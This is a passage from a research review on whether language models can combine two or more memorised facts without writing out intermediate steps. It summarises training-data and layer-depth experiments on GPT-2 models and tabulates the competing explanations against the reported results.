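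Balesni and colleagues found this success surprising and left it unexplained. The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest a reason. Their model could answer questions when the first fact was unpractised, but not when the second was. Llama may well have practised using the creator of Scala as a second hop during pretraining, whereas nothing had prepared it to use Hay's birthplace that way. Nobody has tested this link directly, but a researcher could teach a model two sets of invented facts, use only one set as second hops in training questions, and then pair facts from each set with new first facts.

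### How much practice, and how many layers

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how many training questions a model needs. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model from scratch on profiles of 500 invented people, each with 20 relations such as instructor or adviser. The training text also included questions with two, three or four hops, and the test questions used new combinations. The table gives the smallest number of training questions, among those tried, that brought test accuracy above 80%. The number of possible questions follows from the design.

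| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 (the fewest tried) | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% |

Accuracy was only 6% with half the listed number of four-hop questions and 100% with the full number. Yao and colleagues reasonably describe the growth as exponential, although this rests on three points, and the first is only an upper limit. The falling share in the last column suggests that the model learned a general method, since memorising individual answers wouldn't help with the test questions.

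Models with more layers didn't need fewer training questions. On a smaller dataset of 250 people and 10 relations, the researchers compared GPT-2 models with 12, 24 and 36 layers; the deeper models were also wider. With 40,000 four-hop training questions, accuracy was 9%, 10% and 11%. With 80,000, it was 96% for the smallest model and nearly 100% for the other two. A researcher who had tried only 40,000 questions might have concluded that even 36 layers are too few for four hops.

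The order of the training questions also made a large difference. When the 12-layer model learned two-hop questions first, then three-hop and then four-hop ones, it needed 100,000 four-hop questions and 132,000 easier ones on the larger set, instead of 2 million four-hop questions. Mixing in the same easier questions from the start helped much less. The architecture and number of layers were the same in both cases.

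Yao and colleagues attribute the need for more training data mainly to the number of possible combinations of relations. When they allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from the base amount of 20,000. But fixing those relations also lets the model merge the first two hops into a single fact, and it leaves 40,000 possible questions, as many as in the two-hop task. The experiment therefore doesn't fully separate the effect of the number of combinations from the effect of the number of steps.

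Depth did matter in shallower models. The researchers varied the number of layers from two to five on the smaller set, giving each task an amount of data that was enough for 12 layers:

| Layers | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 13% | 25% |
| 3 | 96% | 55% | 38% |
| 4 | 97% | 100% | 83% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

Questions with more hops required more layers. Tests on a 12-layer model showed that this was because it had learned to look up the facts one after another, in progressively higher layers. Replacing parts of its state showed that it relied on the first bridge mainly in layer 1, on the second in layers 2 and 3, and on later results in higher layers.

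Each layer also adds about 7 million weights, but the extra storage can't explain the pattern, because the 2,500 facts take up only about 14,000 bits and the layers of the two-layer model could hold 28 million. Trainability and data remain possible explanations. The two-layer model did better on four-hop questions than on three-hop ones, perhaps because it had four times as many of them to learn from, so more training might have raised its other scores. Yao and colleagues didn't test each depth with different amounts of data, and they describe the experiment as preliminary.

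They also prove a lower bound on the number of layers L for k hops:

L ≥ k / (8·p·d·H)

where p is the number of bits of precision, d the width and H the number of attention heads. In their questions, the relations come before the person's name, so the model can process them before it knows whom the question is about. The few tokens from the name onwards must then receive enough information to distinguish every possible combination of relations. The number of combinations that lead to different results can grow exponentially with k, while L layers can pass on only a limited number of bits.

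The proof assumes that the choice of which tokens to attend to doesn't depend on the person's name, and it applies to the worst possible set of relations. Its constant is so small that, with 16-bit numbers, a width of 768 and 12 heads, the bound doesn't require a second layer until there are more than a million hops. The bound supports the claim that depth must eventually grow, but it doesn't explain why two layers were too few for two hops.

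Ordinary text may provide little of the practice these models needed. In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2026), from the same series as Ye and colleagues' maths experiments, the prompt gives three people's birth years and says that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them. The model must give the birth year of one of the others. No model reliably beat the 33% expected from guessing, even with 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens. Models of that size typically have about 32 layers, and two lookups within a prompt should need only a few. The models that Detkov and colleagues tested had no trouble with two hops in a prompt, so more or different training can evidently teach the skill.

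### Explanations against results

In the grid, "fits" means the result is what the explanation would predict, and "open" means the result doesn't help decide whether the explanation is right. "Ruled out" applies only to the models and questions in that row.

| Result | Too few layers | Later layers can't use the second fact | Too little practice | Too little room | Missing experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
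| Large models combine two facts reliably from the prompt, but not from memory | Rules out a limit of one lookup per pass | Fits | Fits | Fits | The same questions for models that differ only in depth |
| Back-patching corrects 32–66% of failures | Fits | Fits | Open | Open | Layers chosen on some questions and tested on others |
| Small models seem to store each fact twice | Open | Fits | Fits | Fits | Several depths at equal weights, each with its own tuning |
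| Four shared layers run twice succeed where eight distinct layers fail | Ruled out | Fits | Ruled out as the only cause | Ruled out | The same comparison in a large pretrained model |
| Storing invented facts in the right order doesn't help | Open | Rules out order alone, but not the form of the bridge | Fits | Open | The same facts, with some practised as second hops |
| Models with 12, 24 and 36 layers all need about the same number of four-hop questions | Ruled out | Open | Fits | Ruled out | The same depths at equal width |
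| Between two and five layers, more hops need more layers | Fits | Fits | Open | Ruled out | Every depth with every amount of data, at equal weights |
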